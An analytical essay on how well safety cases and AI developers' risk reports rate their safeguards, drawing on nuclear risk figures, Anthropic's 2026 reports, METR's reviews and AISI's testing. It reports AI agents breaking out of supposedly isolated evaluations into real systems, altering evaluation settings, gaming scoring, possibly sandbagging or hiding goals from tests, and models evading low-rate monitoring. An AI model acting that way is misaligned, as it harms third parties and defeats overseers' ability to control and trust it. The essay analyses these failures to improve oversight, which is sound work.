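Because inquiries follow failures, these three cases can't show how often safeguards work as claimed. Suppose 1,000 operators write safety cases and only 50 badly overrate a safeguard. If those 50 each have a 10% chance of an accident and the others have a 0.1% chance, we would expect about five accidents in the first group and one in the second. Investigators would then find a badly overrated safeguard in five of six inquiries, even though only 5% of operators had made that mistake. Feynman partly avoided this problem by examining the engines and software, which hadn't caused the accident, but most inquiries concentrate on what failed.

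Using an industry's full operating record also avoids this problem, because the record includes every year without an accident. Nuclear engineers calculate a reactor's *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage its fuel. They list events that could start an accident, multiply the frequency of each by the chance that the protections fail, and add up the results.

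The best-known early calculation, the American Rasmussen report of the 1970s, estimated the risk of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. The reference text *Nuclear Safety* explains that this implied one core melt somewhere in the world every 40 years if 500 reactors were running. The estimate was higher than the risk people had implicitly assumed before, so it made the industry's view less optimistic.

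By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,800 reactor-years. The Rasmussen figure implies 0.74 core melts in that time. There were three accidents with core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one in about 4,900 reactor-years. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, and counting them separately gives five core melts, or one in about 3,000 reactor-years. If the Rasmussen figure were right for every reactor, there would be a 4% chance of at least three independent accidents and a 0.1% chance of at least five.

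The smaller count is better for that test because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, but a figure per reactor-year should predict how many reactors will melt, and the larger count is better for estimating that. Analysts also disagree about whether to include partial melts at small early plants. A defender of the Rasmussen figure could leave out Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the American study didn't cover, and argue that reactors have since become safer.

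*Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites the researchers Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who write that statistical studies of accidents have "almost universally" found that these calculations greatly underestimate the risk.

One possible reason is that the event that starts an accident can also make the protections against it more likely to fail. Wortman (2021) argues that calculations of core damage frequency can't account for this link and are therefore biased towards optimism. Suppose a plant's emergency pumps fail in 1% of tests, but one emergency in ten is a flood that always disables them. If the pumps fail at the tested rate in all other emergencies, they will fail in 10.9% of emergencies overall, about 11 times as often as in tests. ONR also warns operators against treating linked hazards, such as an earthquake and a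 tsunami, as separate events.

The calculations can also differ widely for very similar plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared two reactors built to the same design, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. Some events were reportedly calculated to be 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. For another pair of reactors, the calculated risk of an accident differed by a factor of about 13, but the difference fell to a factor of two after engineers redid the calculations. These gaps show that the figures are imprecise, but not that they are too low on average.

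There is still too little operating experience to check the much lower figures for newer designs. *Core Damage Frequency (CDF)* (2011), an exhibit filed with the American nuclear regulator, lists about one accident in two million reactor-years for Westinghouse's AP1000. A thousand accident-free reactor-years would be weak evidence for that figure, because a reactor 200 times as dangerous would have a 90% chance of the same record.

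None of this evidence isolates the effect of control, because regulators and outside consultants use the same methods as the operators and so can make the same mistakes. The private energy auditors whose software overestimated the savings from insulation are a similar case.

### Do safety cases encourage the mistake?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. The objection, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises it, is that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson has also suggested that regulators who read the finished argument may adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of challenging it.

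Haddon-Cave reached a similar view of military safety cases, which he called "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He recommended keeping them, but having the ministry write them itself, making them shorter and more focused on serious dangers, and renaming them "Risk Cases". Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

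Others doubt that safety cases are the problem. In a mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is so important, engineers who certify aircraft under delegated authority don't suffer badly from it. The MAX accidents a few years later suggest that some of them might. But the accidents also weaken the argument against safety cases, because a doubtful assumption had survived a certification system built mainly around detailed rules. Another engineer, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, drew on personal experience rather than measurements. This engineer knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both safety-case and rule-based systems, and had seen no systematic bias in either.

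Defenders of safety cases also argue that a structured argument exposes weak claims better than a checklist does. A checklist may record only that engineers tested a valve. In a structured argument they have to explain what the test proves, so a reviewer can ask whether they tested the valve at the pressure expected in an accident. Authors can also record their doubts next to each claim. ONR asks them to state any weaknesses clearly in the summary or main conclusions, and warns inspectors about a "good news culture" in which authors play down problems or postpone them.

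The Nimrod safety case offers evidence for both sides. It was full of mistakes, but its authors had marked their assessment of most hazards as unfinished, including the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft XV230. Recording these doubts didn't help because the people who approved the work hadn't read it properly.

Some researchers have tried to quantify such doubts by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors usually support their methods with a plausible example instead of an experiment.

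The evidence for checklists is not clearly better than the evidence for safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, although they reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. They point out that nobody has found out whether most safety activities work and are worth their cost.

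## AI developers' risk reports and their later corrections

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reassessed the four dangers the company had rated in February and corrected its earlier assessment without a disaster to prompt it. The August ratings in the table come from two close readings of that report, one by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and one on the personal security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

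| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI that automates research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

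*Misalignment* means that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend and would object to.

### How a developer arrives at "very low"

In February, Anthropic's staff described how each danger might happen, what the models could do and which safeguards were in place, and judged how much risk remained. They considered both the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If a rival's unprotected model gives the same help with a weapon, Anthropic's contribution may be close to zero even though the total risk is high.

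The result is given in words such as "low" and "very low", and Mowshowitz doubts that these have strict definitions. Where the August report does give numbers, they span a wide range. For novel weapons, Mowshowitz reports, it gives each well-resourced group a 1% to 10% chance of trying to make one, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. With ten such groups, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest estimates Mowshowitz mentions. The highest is 400 times the lowest, and Mowshowitz thinks even the highest is too low.

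A simple formula for the risk that remains on one route to harm is

h(1 − cs)

where h is the expected harm without safeguards, c is the share of traffic on which the safeguards run, and s is the share of harm they stop when they are running. A developer then adds up the routes. An efficacy error sets s too high, and a delivery error sets c too high because staff believe a safeguard is on when it is off. A *coverage error* leaves a route, or part of the system, out of the assessment altogether.

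A developer can greatly understate the remaining risk by leaving out a small source of harm. Suppose the public could do 100 units of harm without safeguards, and filters on all public traffic stop 99% of it, leaving one unit. If contractors could do two units of harm and no filter applies to them, the remaining harm is three units. A developer that left out contractors would report only a third of that, even though contractors could do just a fiftieth as much harm as the public could without safeguards.

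### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's February rating for known weapons relied partly on filters, which the company calls blocking classifiers, and on its vetting of anyone exempt from them. In May 2025 Anthropic had written that its staff vetted exempt users by hand, checking whether a user's organisation was legitimate, complied with company policies and kept information secure.

Neither safeguard covered the contractors whose feedback Anthropic uses to train its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the filters had not run on any of the contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the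 models instead of only rating fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the kind of person the February rating considered.

A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged exchanges, so nobody received a warning. Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open, and has since acknowledged that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

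That was a delivery error, because Anthropic meant the filters to run and they did not. It was also a coverage error, because the report did not list the platforms as a route to harm. This omission may have prolonged the delivery error. If staff had listed the platforms, they would have had to ask which safeguards ran there, and might have found the gap two months earlier.

The same platforms had another failure. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had been using models outside their assigned work. Their access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

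### What the review of the chats could show

To look for misuse, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model screen every message people sent through the platforms in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from *red-teaming*, exercises in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful uses.

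This is good evidence against widespread misuse. If the screen has an 80% chance of catching each dangerous conversation, independently of the others, it would miss all five in a group of five only about once in 3,000 times, though it would miss a lone one a fifth of the time. Misuse is harder to rule out in the red-teaming transcripts, because real misuse could look much like an exercise. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

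Anthropic also argued that the conversations were mostly short, whereas serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. Mowshowitz agrees that long interactions are more dangerous, but thinks a single answer could matter a lot to someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge.

Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low", even though it thinks the gap very probably caused no additional harm. Its broader concern was that discovering the gap made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. That seems right, since its checks missed this gap for eleven months and could miss others for as long.

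Anthropic kept its rating for novel weapons but changed the threshold it measures models against. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who want such weapons, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August report that its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

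### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic changed its misalignment rating for a different reason. In August 2026 it moved the rating from "very low" to "low", and it later explained in the safety summary for its Fable 5.1 model that recent incidents had increased its uncertainty. It also maintained that its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating. In a June copy of the summary for its Mythos 5 model, Anthropic had described alignment risk as remaining "low", but in a July copy it wrote "very low". The company may have been correcting a slip.

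Those arguments divide misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that would appear in many situations, and unknown problems that would appear only in particular ones. The expected harm from each kind is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. Mowshowitz accepts this formula as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone could measure its terms.

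A company can reasonably raise a risk rating even if its argument for a lower one hasn't changed, because the argument might be wrong. Suppose a company is 90% sure of an argument that puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, and believes the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument fails. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900. If new incidents reduce its confidence to 80%, the risk rises to about 1 in 480, even if nobody has found a flaw in the argument. In both cases, most of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so the 1 in 10,000 figure has little effect on the total.

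Mowshowitz objects that the August report never supported an overall risk rating of "very low". In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Mowshowitz would rate the overall risk at least "low" and perhaps "medium".

Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents. The review found the misalignment section largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also reported that senior staff had argued for and against raising the rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A review by the developer's own model is hardly independent, but it did produce criticism that the developer published.

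Much of Anthropic's argument depends on monitoring. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model that wanted to do serious damage would have to plan or attempt it many times, so the company would catch it at least once. If monitors examine a share q of the model's activity and recognise every harmful attempt they examine, the chance of catching at least one of n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 25%, ten attempts give a 94% chance of at least one detection. But ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of some internal traffic, including the traffic that produced its cybersecurity incidents. At that rate, 100 attempts give an 18% chance of at least one detection, and 1,000 give 86%. Real monitors also miss some of what they examine. Mowshowitz reports that a later stage of Anthropic's system cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of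 the genuine detections.

### Evaluations that reached the real internet

Developers test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a practice target. They often turn off the safeguards that would stop it from attempting this, so they rely on the test network's isolation from the internet to protect everyone else. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that this isolation had failed.

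In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. OpenAI also reported that five agents had run commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). Such changes are a particular problem for risk assessments, which depend on evaluations to show what a model can and will do.

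Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. The office wrote that the earliest incident Anthropic had identified by then had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found in a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported the result in September.

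In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all the evaluations. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

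Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and concluded that it should not have inferred so confidently what the models believed from what they wrote. Staff reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model wrote more often that it might cause harm, but its behaviour did not change much, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. In a simulated version of the task, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

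The open connection was a delivery error, since Anthropic mistakenly believed it had isolated the tests. Its pre-release tests, which are themselves a safeguard, had also failed to reveal the potential for misbehaviour this severe, which was an efficacy error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident to both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

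A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute supports the view that faulty isolation was only part of the problem. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten runs (about 8%) a model acted against real targets without authorisation, according to ai.rud.is. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two.

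Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, and that the safeguards on its public products would have added protection. It tested these safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the cybersecurity filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, while another set of filters would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's mistaken view that nothing was real. A monitor that relies on the model's account of events is therefore not a fully independent safeguard. Good results on these incidents are also weaker evidence than good results on cases Anthropic had not seen when it introduced the monitors.

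### Efficacy, coverage or delivery

Anthropic has disclosed several other errors of this kind. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it clarified that its red-teamers had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. An employee whose work the monitoring system didn't cover also started agents that could act without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was accidental but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

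Developers also try to hide a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers, from the system that rewards it during training. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score, and monitors that read the reasoning become less useful. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an unnoticed error exposed about 8% of the reasoning in Mythos Preview's training, after earlier lapses with other models. The August report gave the share of affected training episodes as 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic previously believed it had removed almost every source of such exposure.

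| What Anthropic assumed | What it found | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Filters or its own vetting covered every user | Neither covered 50,000 contractors | Delivery, and coverage in the February report |
| Its tests had no internet access | The connection was open | Delivery |
| Tests before release would reveal severe misbehaviour | They gave no warning of it | Efficacy |
| Red-teamers had tested the monitoring system | They had tested one component | Coverage |
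| Training rewards did not depend on written reasoning | In some episodes they did | Delivery |
| Filters kept certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of training data | The filters had not worked for several model generations | Delivery |

Most of these errors concern whether a safeguard was in place. In Michigan, contractors had generally installed the insulation, but the forecasting software overstated the savings. Anthropic's errors were closer to counting savings from insulation that no one had installed. An insider should be best placed to avoid this kind of mistake, because a company can inspect its own settings and an outsider usually can't.

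Efficacy errors may be common too, but they are harder to find. The company can check its configuration to see whether a filter is off, but it discovers that a filter is weak only when someone gets past it and the company notices. The six rows therefore don't show that Anthropic accurately judges the strength of its working safeguards. They do show that the company often learned of a problem from something other than the safeguard itself, such as a tip, a rival's announcement or the sudden loss of a colleague's computing jobs.

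### Why the most open developer looks the worst

Nearly all of these corrections come from Anthropic. A developer can only correct a rating it has published, and when Anthropic published a trial version of its misalignment report in October 2025, it knew of no such document from another leading developer. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI has disclosed serious incidents, but an incident report is not a correction to a published rating.

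Counting disclosed errors can rank developers in the wrong order. Suppose one developer makes 20 serious errors, finds half and publishes all ten. Another makes 40, finds a quarter and publishes two of those ten. The second developer would rank as more careful because it published one-fifth as many errors, even though it made twice as many.

It is also unclear how representative Anthropic's disclosures are. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, values the risk reports for their transparency but notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz found the August report mildly reassuring, provided Anthropic had not left out the worst. The company did withhold one incident completely, which the review by Mythos 5 rated among the most informative about the model's alignment. The search of 481 million transcripts gives some assurance that no similar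 break-ins remain undiscovered, but it would not reveal other kinds of error.

### Have developers ever been too cautious?

Every error in the table made Anthropic's models look safer than they were. Errors that made a model look more dangerous than it was would rarely be discovered, because a developer that withholds a harmless model doesn't find out that releasing it would have done no harm.

The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's caution therefore had some basis, although the review can't show how much harm the delay prevented. OpenAI also slowed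 the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A company that acts on risks it can't rule out will sometimes be too cautious, but its decision may still be sensible if the possible harm is large enough.

Anthropic also loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. It may have decided that they blocked too much legitimate work, but commercial pressure could lead a company to make the same change even if its earlier safeguards had not been too cautious.

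## Outside reviews and tests of AI developers' safety arguments

Anthropic found most of the errors in its risk reports through its own searches or a tip. In three successive reviews, the outside group METR accepted the company's overall rating of a risk but doubted some of the reasons for it.

### A rating based on 16 people

In its February report, Anthropic considered the risk that AI might do research by itself and greatly speed up technical progress. The company thought this could upset the balance of power between nations, or lead to catastrophe if the AI had dangerous goals. It rated the risk as "very low" because it believed Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from being able to fully automate research in important fields. It focused on AI research, which its staff know best, and treated that field as an early warning for others.

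Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The company reported that none of them thought so.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that the original answers were less reassuring, with three people saying it was likely and two saying it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds. METR (2026) objected to counting one of them as a no, because that person never directly answered the question.

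Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so corrections could only lower the number who said the model qualified. Suppose 4 of the 16 believed it qualified, and a quarter of each group misread the question and gave the opposite answer. Six people would say yes, three of them by mistake. Talking to those six would correct the three mistaken answers but miss the believer who had mistakenly said no, so the final count would be three instead of four. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people it followed up with, although METR received only summaries of the conversations.

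Even a unanimous survey could not have justified "very low", because the lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%. Employees who thought there was a 1% chance that the model met the threshold would have had to choose the same answer as those who thought the chance was 40%. If a model that met the threshold would lead to catastrophe one time in 100, the risk would be 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 1 in 250 in the second.

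METR also thought the wording might encourage low answers, because the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model qualified, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. METR doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own productivity, based on its experience running randomised trials with programmers.

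A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If choosing what to study takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI does everything else almost instantly, research could go nearly ten times as fast while still depending on humans. By August this had become a more practical concern. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

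METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 had been very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research. The public had also used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. The lack of reports is evidence that it couldn't, because many users had reason to try and would probably have told others if they succeeded. If a reviewer thought there was a 20% chance that the model was capable, and an 80% chance that a capable model would have prompted such a report by then, the lack of one would reduce the 20% to about 5%. Anthropic did not have most of this evidence when it rated the risk.

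### Agreement on the rating, doubts about the reasons

METR's two earlier reviews concerned *sabotage*, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. In both cases Anthropic had rated the risk very low but not negligible. Its argument combined general claims about the model with an assessment of each route by which sabotage might cause harm. The table shows METR's verdicts from the March review and from its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

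| METR's review | Overall rating | Low risk on each route | General claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Agreed | Agreed on all nine | Agreed with one, mostly agreed with two |
| March 2026 | Agreed | Agreed on five, mostly agreed on three | Agreed with three, uncertain about one |

METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to succeed in hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR suspected that the model could tell when a test was artificial. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

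A reviewer can doubt one such claim and still accept the rating, because several things must go wrong before sabotage causes a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that tests miss them, and a 5% chance that the model then succeeds. The risk is 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who thinks the tests would miss such goals half the time would put the risk at 1 in 2,000, which might still count as "very low". But if several parts of an argument rely on the same evidence, one mistake can weaken them all. METR noted that the case for three of the eight routes in the March report depended on the same assessment of the model's alignment.

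METR did not rate the risks higher than Anthropic's staff did in any of these three reviews. We might expect higher ratings from METR if being responsible for the safeguards made the staff too hopeful. However, METR read the company's arguments before giving its own view, and two groups can describe a risk in the same words while their estimates of it differ fivefold.

In March, METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is weaker evidence about sabotage than about research ability, because users would notice a model that could do a researcher's job, but a model with hidden goals might behave well until it had a good opportunity.

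METR's questions sometimes uncovered factual errors. In 2025 Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on what its models wrote in their reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Anthropic (2025) confirms that it edited the report in response to its reviewers. METR's objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant.

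A reviewer's list of objections can get shorter without the evidence getting stronger. METR dropped two objections to the February report because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and to describe the assumed software improvements as "modest". Those changes would make the report's account of the survey more accurate but would not improve the survey itself.

### Google DeepMind's claim that its model couldn't scheme

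Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

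In the formula for the risk on one route to harm, h(1 − cs), h is the harm without safeguards. A developer that argues its model lacks an ability is claiming that h is small, not that a safeguard works. If the developer is wrong, it has made a baseline error, which is not evidence that it overrates its safeguards. Anthropic's argument about automated research was also an inability argument.

However, DeepMind's argument also depended on a safeguard, human oversight. A model needs exceptional stealth only if people are watching closely enough to stop a less stealthy one. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues noted that the argument confused the claim that a model is incapable with the claim that humans can control it. If DeepMind overrated its human oversight, it could also have overrated the stealth a model would need.

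Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or four months of full-time work in total. They came from an AI governance taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, from City St George's, University of London, and from SaferAI. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked mostly from published documents.

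Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers look for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail. They read the safety case separately before comparing notes, worked out for themselves how the system could cause harm, and wrote three counter-arguments. They tried to show that the system was unsafe in order to offset confirmation bias, a long-standing concern among critics of safety cases.

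Some of their objections were about missing definitions. DeepMind had not said how much harm counts as severe, or whether the "AI model" included the tools and software connected to it. It said the case covered "internal deployment" but didn't specify whether that meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A model that a few researchers use has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that helps maintain Google's search engine.

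The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike failure would meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm (losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties), but the Knight Capital loss would not. Both were accidents, so a defender of the claim could reply that deliberate sabotage is harder to get past colleagues. Even so, both cases show that a harmful change can pass ordinary checks without a highly skilled saboteur to hide it.

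The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. The tests covered a narrow range of tasks, and DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly. The company was also likely to keep improving the abilities that the case assumed were missing, because planning and understanding other minds make a model more useful.

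Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard suited to deciding whether to deploy a model. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for that purpose or had published it as research, and some of the omissions would matter much less in a research paper. They praised DeepMind for explaining its argument and some of the argument's weaknesses unusually clearly, and for releasing its tests.

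Much of the criticism may have come from the reviewers' experience rather than the formal method. They had already noticed many of the concerns in their first unstructured reading, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted them more easily. Two reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence using a formal theory of confirmation. They said the exercise helped them think, but they did not find its outputs useful.

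### Wrong, unsupported or untestable

A reviewer who criticises a safety argument may mean that its conclusion is false, that the evidence does not establish it, or that no available evidence could show whether it is true. Only a false conclusion shows that the developer misjudged the risk.

Anthropic's February rating for known weapons was too low, and the company raised it after finding that its filters had not covered contractors. METR had not reviewed that part of the report, and it might have missed the error anyway, because the error was in the company's settings rather than its reasoning.

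The February rating for automated research appears to have been right but poorly supported. Poor support matters even when a rating is right, because the next one may be wrong. One correct rating also can't show whether a developer is overconfident. Suppose a company's evidence justifies a 20% chance of danger each time, but it reports 1%. Any single rating has an 80% chance of looking correct, but over ten independent ratings we would expect about two dangerous cases, compared with 0.1 under the company's figures.

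DeepMind's main claim was that its model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". Barrett and colleagues called this claim untestable. Nobody has a version of Gemini known to have become misaligned by accident. Researchers can instead study a model trained to misbehave, but it may behave differently from an accidentally misaligned one. METR raised a similar problem in 2025, when Anthropic cited exercises in which auditors had found flaws that researchers had planted. METR thought those flaws were too obvious to show that the auditors would catch subtle ones.

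Developers can make some untestable claims testable by wording them more precisely. If a company doesn't define "severe harm", for example, it and its critics could both say they were right after an accident that costs $500 million. METR wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks Opus 4.6 would fail to complete, so that completing one would clearly contradict the prediction.

### Tests of the safeguards themselves

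The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to defeat developers' safeguards, which tests their efficacy more directly than reading the developers' arguments. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains its latest overall results and draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI reports finding ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. These included *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

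A successful attack doesn't prove that a developer overrated its safeguards. A company that expects its filters to stop 99% of attempts expects some to succeed. To find an efficacy error, testers would have to compare the protection the developer predicted with their own measurements. AISI mainly published combined results and did not set out to compare individual developers, so its report can't show which developer, if any, overrated its safeguards.

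The effort an attack requires is more informative than the fact that one exists. AISI found that, for certain kinds of request, jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. Safeguards can therefore improve greatly without becoming unbeatable. But expert effort may overstate the protection if others can copy a successful attack or if attackers can automate the search for attacks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

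The strength of safeguards also varies greatly between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests by the research organisation FAR.AI on four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on two models held, but FAR.AI could reliably defeat those on the other two for less than $300 each. The safeguards that held might still fail against a better-funded attacker.

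### What limits the reviewers

METR learned much more about Anthropic's models than the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case learned about Gemini, but had to accept restrictions in return. It signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews. Anthropic did not block them, although METR reworded one minor criticism in March to reveal less about how the company had trained its models. METR was free to say publicly that it was conducting the reviews, so outsiders might have noticed if one had never appeared. Even so, reviewers who will need a company's cooperation again have a reason to soften their criticism.

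In 2025, even with greater access, METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. It also planned to compare the company's written answers with what employees said in private interviews, but by the time it published, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account was consistent with the answers.

Reviews are also slow compared with the pace of new models. METR took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April 2026, to complete its official review of the automated research section, which was about five pages long. METR's conclusions covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic had announced the more powerful Mythos Preview before the review was finished.

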